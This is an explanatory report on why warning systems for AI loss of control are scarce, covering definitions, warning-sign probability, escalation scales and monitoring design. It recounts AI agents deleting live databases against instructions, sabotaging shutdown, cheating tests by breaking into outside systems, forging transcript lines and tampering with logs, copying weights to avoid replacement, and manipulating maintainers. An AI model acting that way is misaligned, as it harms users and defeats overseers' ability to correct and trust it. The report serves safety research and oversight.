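# Detecting loss of control: why there are few warning systems for misaligned AI agents

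## What loss of control means and who could notice it

Loss of control, in AI safety, is a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. The main concern is agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (where programmers type commands), a browser or other software. A coding agent asked to repair a program may work unattended for an afternoon, reading hundreds of files, editing some of them, running tests and installing software. Agents now work this way for hours or days, and some have acted against the wishes of the people who built or used them. Somebody has to notice this behaviour before anyone can stop it, and it is far from settled who that would be or what they would have to see.

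### The basic terms

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something its developer or user does not want. This differs from a plain mistake, such as an agent misreading a file name and overwriting the wrong document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment for governments, gives a toy example of misalignment. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still played well enough, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot.

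Scheming is the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The coin agent hid nothing, but models in some laboratory tests described in the same report came closer to scheming. Researchers gave the models a goal to reach "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about this when the researchers confronted them. Because the researchers supplied the goal, the tests are better evidence of concealment than of misalignment.

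People need records to catch an agent concealing something. A transcript records what an agent read, wrote and did during one run, including every file it opened and every command it typed. It may also include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model answered questions about dangerous skills after reading that a high score might lead its developers to remove those skills. Its chain of thought contained the line "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" Someone who saw only the final answers would have had only the score to judge by. A monitor is a person, program or AI model that reviews an agent's activity and flags suspect cases. It can be as simple as a script that flags every command to delete a backup, or it can be a second AI model that reads transcripts and flags unusual ones.

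A misaligned agent can still be under control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that developers might keep an unaligned system in check with sufficient safety measures. They also say that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, which is more open to dispute.

### Competing definitions

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the American policy research institute RAND, uses "loss of control" for situations where human oversight does not adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. The term applies whether or not people can later recover control.

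The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a scenario as loss of control only if AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. The 2026 report's wording makes clear that a scenario still counts if recovery is possible but extremely costly. The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act uses a much looser definition, which covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

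Researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave up on a single definition and proposed degrees instead. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to put a price on the outcome. They sorted these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). Three degrees came out of the exercise:

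- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

The line above deviation lies at roughly $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues took it from an American government risk assessment of 2011, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted the figure for inflation. Their scale is logarithmic:

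position = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The top of the scale, 100, represents $550 trillion in damage. The $1.4 billion line falls at about 62, and a loss of $1 million would score 41. The authors call the boundaries inexact. They also lacked better data for persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate as for severity. Because both axes use the same number, the graph cannot distinguish a brief disaster from a small harm that nobody can stop. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, which leaves the deviation band empty. The literature they searched had estimated the cost of catastrophes, which are far larger than the failures people can already observe.

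*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives a control-theoretic account of loss of control, using a hazard analysis method from safety-critical industries. It treats a supervised system as a loop. A controller, such as an engineer, chooses a control action, such as an order to stop. An actuator carries the order to the controlled process, which here includes the AI. A sensor returns information about that process, and the controller interprets it using a process model, which is the controller's own picture of how the process behaves. The system has safety constraints, which are bounds it must stay within, and its controllers have lost control when it runs outside them.

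On this account, the fault can lie anywhere in the loop. The order to stop may never be given, may come too late, or may be lifted too soon. The engineer may also have false beliefs about the system. For example, tests may seem to have verified a model's alignment when the model recognised the tests and behaved well only while they lasted. Barrett and colleagues include a case in which an aligned AI refuses an order because obeying would put the system in a hazardous state. If that can happen, alignment does not guarantee control, at least in the sense of obedience, and the claim by Uuk and colleagues needs a qualification.

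### One deleted database, several verdicts

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted data that its user, a small car rental software company called PocketOS, had told it to keep. The agent came from Cursor, a maker of coding tools, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that its instructions barred destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for one. According to a post by the founder, Jeremy Crane, covered in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the agent was doing a routine task when it erased the company's live database in about nine seconds, causing 30 hours of disruption. Tom's Hardware reported that the cloud provider Railway later restored the data, apparently in full.

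In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and deleted records on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). Later that year, Stix and colleagues used a deletion of this kind to show how much the official definitions of loss of control differ. It qualifies under the European code because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the *International AI Safety Report*, because regaining control was simple. The PocketOS deletion also meets the first definition but not the second.

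The event only partly fits RAND's definition. Oversight did fail to constrain the agent, and Crane surely wanted none of what followed. But Somani and colleagues mean disruption across essential services and infrastructure, and a weekend of disruption at car rental firms is far less severe. On Apollo's scale, the event is a deviation, because the damage was far below $1.4 billion and the provider could reverse the harm.

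Barrett and colleagues set no minimum level of damage for loss of control, so by their account PocketOS lost control. A safety constraint (keep the live data) was in force, and the system violated it. The control action was a written instruction, which an agent can read and still act against. The incident took nine seconds, which left no time for another control action. The controller's beliefs about the system (the process model) also matter in their analysis, since anyone who relies on a written ban has to believe that it will hold.

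Under the broadest definitions, loss of control already happens to small businesses, and a deleted database makes it easy to detect. There is no confirmed case under the narrowest definitions from which to learn the warning signs. The deletion is better described as an incident, an event in which an AI system in real use, training or testing acted outside its authorised limits. It is harder to say whether misalignment caused it. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy countries, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, though its description is labelled as AI-generated. Chandler instead described an agent ignoring its instructions. A transcript might show which account is more accurate, but only some of the parties would have one.

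### Who could notice

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that it depends on who is meant and at what level. Losing control at a lower level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. For example, Crane lost control of a database for about a day but kept control of a company, and Railway, one step removed, could still recover what PocketOS could not.

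Knowledge is scattered in much the same way. An agent's activity leaves traces with several parties, and their usual holdings look roughly like this:

| Observer | What it can usually see | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training records, test results, transcripts from its own staff's use, activity on its own service | Effects on other people's systems; activity of models running on other people's machines |
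| Business user | The instructions it gave, the agent's visible actions, its own logs, the damage | Training history; similar cases at other firms |
| Cloud or software provider | Accounts and credentials, commands that reach its servers, stored copies of data | The user's intentions; often the agent's reasoning |
| Outside victim | Traces of intrusion on its own machines | Who ran the agent, and for what purpose |
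| Independent evaluator | Whatever models, transcripts and staff the developer makes available | Standing access; the power to demand more |
| Government | Reports from companies, complaints from victims, press coverage | Most of the underlying records |

The developer has the fullest view of an agent's reasoning. It may have the only view in internal deployment, when it uses its own models inside the company, including models it never releases. This advantage is smaller for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines.

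A victim may detect an intrusion without knowing whose agents are responsible. Agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company detected the intrusion on its own infrastructure and recognised it as the work of an autonomous agent system. It did not know whose agents they were. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified them as its own five days after that disclosure.

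Independent evaluators can piece together both halves of such a story if the developer gives them access. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact the result, but the investigators stated that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. According to The Decoder, METR wants such inquiries to go much further and establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. It expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

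### RAND's diagnosis of July 2025

Somani and colleagues' study, published a year before the Hugging Face intrusion, gives the most complete version of the claim this report examines. They wrote that researchers had already seen signs that advanced models were acquiring abilities that could undermine control. However, researchers did not agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control, how safeguards would interact with them, or which warning signs were best. Detection relied on developers' own pre-release tests and monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators. Models might also behave differently in tests than in use, and people could use and modify open models with almost no monitoring.

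The study also found gaps in what happens after a warning. AI companies' published safety frameworks had no common approach to escalation, the process of passing a warning to people with the authority to act on it. Nobody had set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

Containment means stopping a misbehaving agent from spreading, gaining access or doing further damage. Somani and colleagues considered ordinary cybersecurity tools such as firewalls and malware detection essential, but thought they might not be enough. They warned that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before people detect the risk. Mitigation, which means reducing the harm or the chance that it recurs, would then also start late.

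That warning leads to the argument that late detection is what limits containment and mitigation, because a company can cut an agent off from its network only once someone has a reason to do so. RAND is more cautious. It wrote that containment "may be ineffective" in such a case, and it separately called for advances in containment methods, which early detection would not supply.

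## What makes an observation a warning sign

RAND found that researchers did not agree on which warning signs were best. They also use "warning sign" to mean four different things. A capability is something a model could do, such as finding a hole in a sandbox, the sealed-off environment where developers test agents. A propensity is a tendency to do it, which researchers estimate by running the same situation many times. An attempt is a single occasion when an agent tries it, and a harm is the damage done if the agent succeeds.

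Capabilities are the earliest warning sign, but a well-behaved model can have the same skills as a dangerous one. Knowing that a capability is missing is more useful, because a model that cannot find a security flaw will not escape through it.

A model's propensities depend heavily on how the test is set up. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether models would let their computer shut down in the middle of a task. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. *Misalignment Bounty* (2025) reports that the figure was 7 in 100 when the instructions explicitly told o3 to allow the shutdown. The drop suggests that o3 mostly put finishing the task ahead of an order it had not clearly received, but that explanation fits less well for the seven runs in which it sabotaged the shutdown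 despite the explicit instruction.

Observers learn more from an attempt than from a skill, and if the attempt fails, there is still time to act. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that an agent in one of its hacking tests had tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who saw through the scheme and refused the code. Harm is the hardest of the four to dispute, but it comes last. PocketOS had already lost its database when it learned that its agent would override a written ban, although other firms could still learn from the loss.

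From here on, "warning sign" means an observation that is more likely if people are losing control than if they are not, and that comes early enough to act on.

### How much a sign is worth

Probability theory has a standard rule for the first half of that definition:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the sign if the model is misaligned, divided by the chance of seeing it if the model is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 model in 100 hides misaligned goals and that such models are ten times as likely as others to delete a log file without being asked. A deletion multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 99 by ten, which gives odds of 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%.

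Suppose 20 of 2,000 models are misaligned, and half of those 20 delete logs, as do 5% of the other 1,980. Then 10 misaligned models and 99 harmless ones delete logs, so a model that does so has about a 9% chance of being misaligned. Any detection system therefore has to cope with mostly false alarms, but a 9% chance may still be enough reason to take a model off sensitive work.

A sign that is equally common in aligned and misaligned models leaves the probability of misalignment at 1%, however sinister it looks. The absence of a sign can also be evidence. Of the 1,891 models that left their logs alone, 10 are misaligned, or about 0.5%. The probability has halved only because half of the misaligned models would have altered their logs.

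Signs add up if they are independent. A second independent sign with a ratio of ten would bring the odds to 100 to 99, slightly better than even. But five deletions caused by the same badly worded clean-up instruction count as one sign.

### The Indications and Warning scheme

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Their scheme adapts a method that American intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack, such as a build-up of military equipment. An indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that it has happened. They propose seven indicators:

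| Indicator | What it covers | What it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covert pursuit of misaligned goals behind an appearance of alignment | A model complies during training so as to keep its preferred behaviour afterwards |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weakly supervised settings | A model targets the few users open to manipulation and behaves well with the rest |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment, so that he would solve a test meant to keep bots out |
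| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | A model disables a shutdown script |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond set limits | An agent opens unexpected network connections |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competent pursuit of the wrong goal, learned in training | The game-playing agent runs to the coin's old spot |
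| Model and behaviour drift | Gradual loss of alignment over repeated use and feedback | User ratings reward persuasive answers over true ones |

The indications then feed into a scale of warning levels:

- Level 0: no indications anywhere.
- Level 1: indications only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator.
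- Level 3: several real incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators together in the same system, or indications that grow more frequent or sophisticated.
- Level 4: widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm.
- Level 5: control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work, and harm occurs at scale.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma said that Level 3 and Level 4 differ in whether people can, in theory, still reverse the situation.

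The scheme doesn't account for the likelihood ratio, so its evidence varies in strength. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code as an indication of goal misgeneralisation, citing an analysis of more than 7,700 AI-generated files in which about 12% of the code had security flaws. But programmers with no hidden goals also write insecure code, and a harmless model would too. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation when a model copies its own parameters to an outside server because it expects developers to replace it, as some models occasionally did in tests that the same report describes.

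### The Level 2 judgement

In February the report took no position on which level the world had reached. On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three sets of incidents at Level 2. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic had searched 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and got into real systems at three outside organisations. The UK AI Security Institute had recorded 17 unsanctioned actions during its tests, including the attempt on the open-source project.

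The think tank said it chose Level 2 because the behaviour had moved out of test environments into real systems, and because all the incidents matched the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

The published criteria would also support a higher rating. The think tank found two indicators in the Hugging Face intrusion (the other was goal misgeneralisation), which meets a criterion for Level 3. It found three in the open-source case, which also involved deception and manipulation, and that meets a criterion for Level 4. The Level 4 criteria are separated by semicolons, with "and/or" near the end, so it is unclear whether a case has to meet all of them. If it does, the open-source case falls short, because such incidents are not widespread. Verma's test of reversibility also favours a lower rating, because nothing known in early August suggested that people had been unable to stop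 these agents.

Three weeks later, METR reported that the OpenAI agents had spent days working out how to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, and had tried to tamper with logs. Strategic concealment is another Level 4 criterion. Policymakers are supposed to use the levels to decide when to step in, but they cannot do so reliably while one incident fits Level 2, 3 or 4 depending on how a reader interprets the punctuation.

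### Three hard cases

Cheating on a task to get a good score is among the most common kinds of misbehaviour, and observers interpret it in opposite ways. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and apparently did it to get the answers. Lawfare, relaying OpenAI's account, stressed that they were trying to cheat rather than attack anyone. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, noted that models in this test often break in through a different flaw from the one supplied, which he took as a sign of unpredictability rather than rogue intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that misalignment was always going to take this form, in which a system told to succeed at something does so by means that nobody wanted.

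These readings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different hypotheses. Cheating counts as misalignment, but it is much weaker evidence of scheming towards a long-term goal, because training rewards high scores and a model with no long-term goal may cheat to get them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating. The same review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

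Concealment raises the likelihood ratio, though by less than one might expect. When Claude Mythos came across the answer key to a test, Anthropic happened to be running a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words. According to Astral Codex Ten, the output showed the model planning to cover its tracks. But a model trying only to maximize its score would do the same, because it would score nothing if it were caught cheating. A model hiding something that was of no use for its task would be more alarming.

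The second case began in February 2026, when an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). The post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. This looks like manipulation in real use, which would make it Level 2 on the institute's scheme.

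Shambaugh was less sure of what he had seen. In a post that the AI Incident Database reprinted as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that its operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent at all. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break and wrote faster than a person could. The operator, who came forward anonymously, denied ordering the post or reading it in advance, and described routinely sending the agent curt messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". But nobody could verify the operator's story, and the only activity logs came from GitHub, which hosts the code.

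Even if the agent acted alone, it matters who wrote the lines in its personality file that called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down. If the operator wrote them, the agent was playing the part it had been given, and the lesson is about careless operators. If the agent added them itself, as the file allowed, its character had drifted without anyone choosing the change, which is closer to a loss of control. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company had a full record. Shambaugh concluded that the exact scenario does not matter, because personal harassment is now easy to produce either way. That is true of the harm, but the episode is weak evidence about loss of control until someone knows who wrote those lines.

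The third case involves no event. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish losing control of AI, where a system breaks its limits, from losing control to AI, where people gradually hand over decisions. They cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who calls it passive loss of control when people stop exerting meaningful oversight, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who described such an ending as "going out with a whimper". But all seven of their indicators describe the behaviour of AI systems, so a society could hand over most of its decisions to well-behaved models and stay at Level 0.

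Signs that people have handed control to an AI system would have to come from the people's behavior. Suppose a bank's staff overturned 8% of an AI system's loan decisions in the first year and 1% in the third. The system may have improved, or the staff may have stopped reading its decisions. Either could explain the fall, so the bank can't tell from the figures alone which happened. It could find out by adding some deliberately bad decisions to the queue and counting how many the staff catch.

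### Why the most dangerous system might give no sign

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to expect silence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He called the danger a treacherous turn: an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong. The reasoning, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and the Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* also set out, runs roughly as follows:

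1. The system has goals that conflict with what people want.
2. It understands that people would retrain it or shut it down if they knew.
3. While it is weak, cooperation serves its goals better than open conflict.
4. It can keep up the appearance wherever people might check.
5. At some level of ability, it can resist shutdown and take what it wants.

If all five hold, people see only good behaviour until it is too late to act. Bostrom also describes how people would come to trust the AI. Early systems have accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing, and engineers fix the faults. The public learns that smarter systems are safer, which is true for a while. A final round of sandbox tests then goes perfectly.

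Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a blog that went through the book in detail, expected critics to attack this chapter's reasoning as a weak point. The argument can remove the reassurance people would otherwise draw from good test results without treating good behaviour as evidence of danger, which would indeed make it a poor argument. If aligned and treacherous systems behave equally well, the likelihood ratio is one, and a 1% risk of treachery stays at 1% after a good result.

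Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn that doesn't require long deception. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy may do so for years by being useful, with nothing to hide, until it becomes clever enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the difficulty lies with the observers instead. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to people's fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so people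 can leave without embarrassment.

He was writing about the arrival of AI with general, human-like ability, but the argument also applies to loss of control. People act together only when they all know that the others see the danger. Any sign short of the event itself will be open to dispute, so none will bring everyone to act at once. One reader of the essay replied that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to from childhood, and that people could agree on a trigger for AI in advance and practise the response. A scale of warning levels could serve as such a trigger if people could agree on the current level.

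### Visible failures and traces of concealment

Bostrom's critics can answer that a system will try to deceive before it is good at it, and people will catch the clumsy attempts. Much of the record from 2025 fits this. *Misalignment Bounty* lists o3's sabotage and reasoning models that cheated at chess unprompted, and notes that earlier tests had needed strong nudging to make models misbehave. People also discovered that the Replit agent, after wiping a live database in July 2025, had created over 4,000 fake user records and wrongly said that nobody could restore the data, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount.

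The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on behaviour hidden inside AI models, describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn on purpose. Researchers had simple agents learn by trial and error in settings where the rewards favoured betrayal. No agent turned treacherous by itself, although the researchers could easily plant such behaviour by tampering with the training data. An incentive to betray is evidently not enough to make a simple agent treacherous, but this is weak evidence about models that can reason about the people watching them.

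Catching clumsy attempts has a drawback, because developers then train away the visible behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which researchers planted a hidden behaviour in models and then put them through safety training. Sometimes the training taught the models to recognise tests better and hide the behaviour more effectively. Fewer visible failures could therefore result from better alignment or better hiding, much as in Bostrom's story.

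Another reply is that a deceptive model has to keep track of what it is hiding and from whom, and that this work leaves traces. Anthropic's tool picked up the plan that Claude Mythos made, and OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models' chains of thought often mention being tested. This reply challenges the premise that a system can appear well behaved wherever people check. But models do not always write down what drives their answers, and every trace on record comes from an attempt that somebody caught. The reply also fails for the AI with the electrodes, which has not yet thought of a plan and so leaves no trace of one.

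The incidents of 2026 count against the premise that misaligned systems cooperate while they are weak. The agents involved broke rules early and messily, while their developers could still switch them off. After one escape to the open internet, Claude Mythos posted details of its exploit on public websites. However, a model pursuing a test score has no reason to wait for years, so its early rule-breaking is poor evidence about a model with longer plans. The incidents also make other parts of Bostrom's argument more plausible. Models now recognise some tests, hide some of what they do and get past technical barriers, all of which were speculation in 2014.

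The modest damage so far is also no reason for comfort. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* compares being reassured by it to judging a hurricane by the light rain from its first cloud. The same post argues that a real superintelligence would try to prevent any suitable warning shots.

The events of 2026 did more to weaken Yudkowsky's argument. Researchers had warned of such incidents for years, and Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) describes how often others dismissed the warnings as hypothetical or alarmist. This time OpenAI itself used the phrase "warning shot". More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist quoted by Astral Codex Ten, thought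 the letter was mainly meant to create common knowledge that each company might stop if the others did. A disputed sign can therefore bring many people to a shared view, though not necessarily to action, even while sceptics such as Newport remain unconvinced.

The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, who called the incident far more severe than earlier public cases and doubted that another warning as clear would come in time. If she is right, a year without warnings would not be good news unless monitors could have caught an agent that was trying to hide.

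## What a detection system would need

Catching an agent that is trying to hide takes more than monitors. Somebody has to record what the agent does, flag suspicious cases, confirm that they are real, trace them to a model and an operator, pass on the warning, and act on it. If any of these six steps fails, the warning can be lost.

### Recording the activity

Besides a transcript of the run, investigators need a record of the agent's network connections and of any change to its task or permissions. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, would add the organisation's records, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were meant to be in place. They warn that the memory systems of current agents may not keep enough information to reconstruct an incident.

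A record is much less useful if the agent can edit it. In the tests behind the Hugging Face intrusion, where OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with logs, METR found small forged passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These passages showed the agent running one command when it had run another, so a reviewer who read the whole transcript but had no other record could be wrong about what happened.

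A second record, kept on a machine the agent cannot reach, would expose the mismatch. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which is voluntary US government guidance, recommends sending any network traffic an agent needs through a monitored gateway. Investigators could then compare the gateway's log with the agent's transcript.

### Flagging suspect cases

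Three numbers describe how well a company watches its agents. Coverage is the share of agent activity that some monitor examines. Among the cases it examines, a monitor's sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents run ten million sessions a day and that ten of these are dangerous. A monitor examines them all, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%:

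true flags = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false flags = 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one flag in a thousand is real. If each took ten minutes to review, the company would need more than 200 full shifts a day. So it adds a second review, perhaps by a slower and more expensive AI model, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate. That leaves about 8 true flags and 100 false ones a day, few enough for seven people to spend half an hour on each.

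Now halve the coverage, so that the monitors see only five million of the sessions, chosen at random:

| | True flags a day | False flags a day |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage, first monitor | 9 | 10,000 |
| Full coverage, after second review | 8 | 100 |
| Half coverage, first monitor | 4.5 | 5,000 |
| Half coverage, after second review | 4 | 50 |

The company now misses six dangerous sessions a day instead of two. Its reviewers could not tell, because the same share of their flags (about 7%) is real and they have half as many to read. The number of dangerous sessions caught could also fall by more than half. If the unexamined sessions include every session in which agents can access sensitive systems, the monitors might catch nothing that matters.

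The second review is also less reliable than its 1% false alarm rate suggests. That rate probably comes from tests on ordinary sessions, but the 10,000 harmless sessions the second review receives are ones another monitor has already flagged. If it wrongly flags 20% of them, people will have 2,000 false alarms to read instead of 100.

A false alarm rate also means little unless the company states whether it counts actions, sessions or something else. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions will flag about 63% of harmless sessions of 1,000 actions, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Misbehaviour rates have the same problem. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), which examined 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations, points out that tests usually measure misbehaviour over a fixed number of steps, and that readers cannot calculate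 the risk per attempt from such a figure. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking its limits in any given hour has about a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 50 hours.

Some dangerous behaviour breaks no obvious rule. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that had a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live environment and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. A monitor looking for break-ins might have found nothing to flag. The specialists interviewed for the paper put more trust in two other signs: an agent doing far more than its task requires, and an agent using very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal.

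People also notice things that monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those incidents include many kinds of failure besides misbehaving agents, so the figure may not apply to agents specifically. It is still a good reason to give outsiders somewhere to report what they see, as NIST, NSA and CISA recommend.

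### Confirming and tracing

Confirming a flag means working out what the agent did and why, which takes much longer than noticing that something is odd. METR's investigators had to review about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for experiments. They still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

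Bollinger and colleagues found that human reviewers also become less careful as agents prove useful, reading the agents' output less critically and losing track of what the agents have done. An independent source of information helps with this. Barrett and colleagues describe a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read chat messages and flag bomb threats. A human controller also hears of threats from other sources and can compare them with the agent's flags. Without those sources, the controller could not distinguish a quiet week from one in which the agent hid threats.

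Once someone confirms a case, they have to find out whose agent it was and which model it ran on. This can be hard even inside one company. According to OpenAI, many of its research workloads used the same credential to reach an internal store of software packages. An access log entry under that credential would not, by itself, identify the agent responsible.

Reviewers also need a way to connect separate runs. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a shared store, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. In a random sample of 30 runs, METR found 9 that had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. Someone who read only one of those transcripts might have seen an agent cheating on its own test, but would have had little idea how large the operation was.

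Tracing is hardest when no developer is involved. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts how University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that freely available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device. No AI company would have a transcript to give the victim of such a worm.

### Passing the warning on and acting

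On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, a security tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test and discovered that the agents were using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. The company had recorded, flagged and traced the activity correctly, but OpenAI writes that in early July its leaders for incident response still did not know that the message board existed or what it meant.

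People pass on warnings more reliably when they agree on what counts as one. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise limits the operator set. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable risk of one. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, defines a "serious incident" by actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property.

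*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which the choice of definition matters. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. This looks like a control incident under the American definition, but the European one seems to exclude it because nobody was harmed. It is also unclear whether to count one incident or twenty, a question Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems.

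Companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Worried employees could make useful whistleblowers but may not know whom in government to contact, as in a hypothetical case in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024). *AI Emergency Preparedness* proposes a hotline with trained staff, regular government interviews with employees, and inspectors stationed inside companies, as in the nuclear industry.

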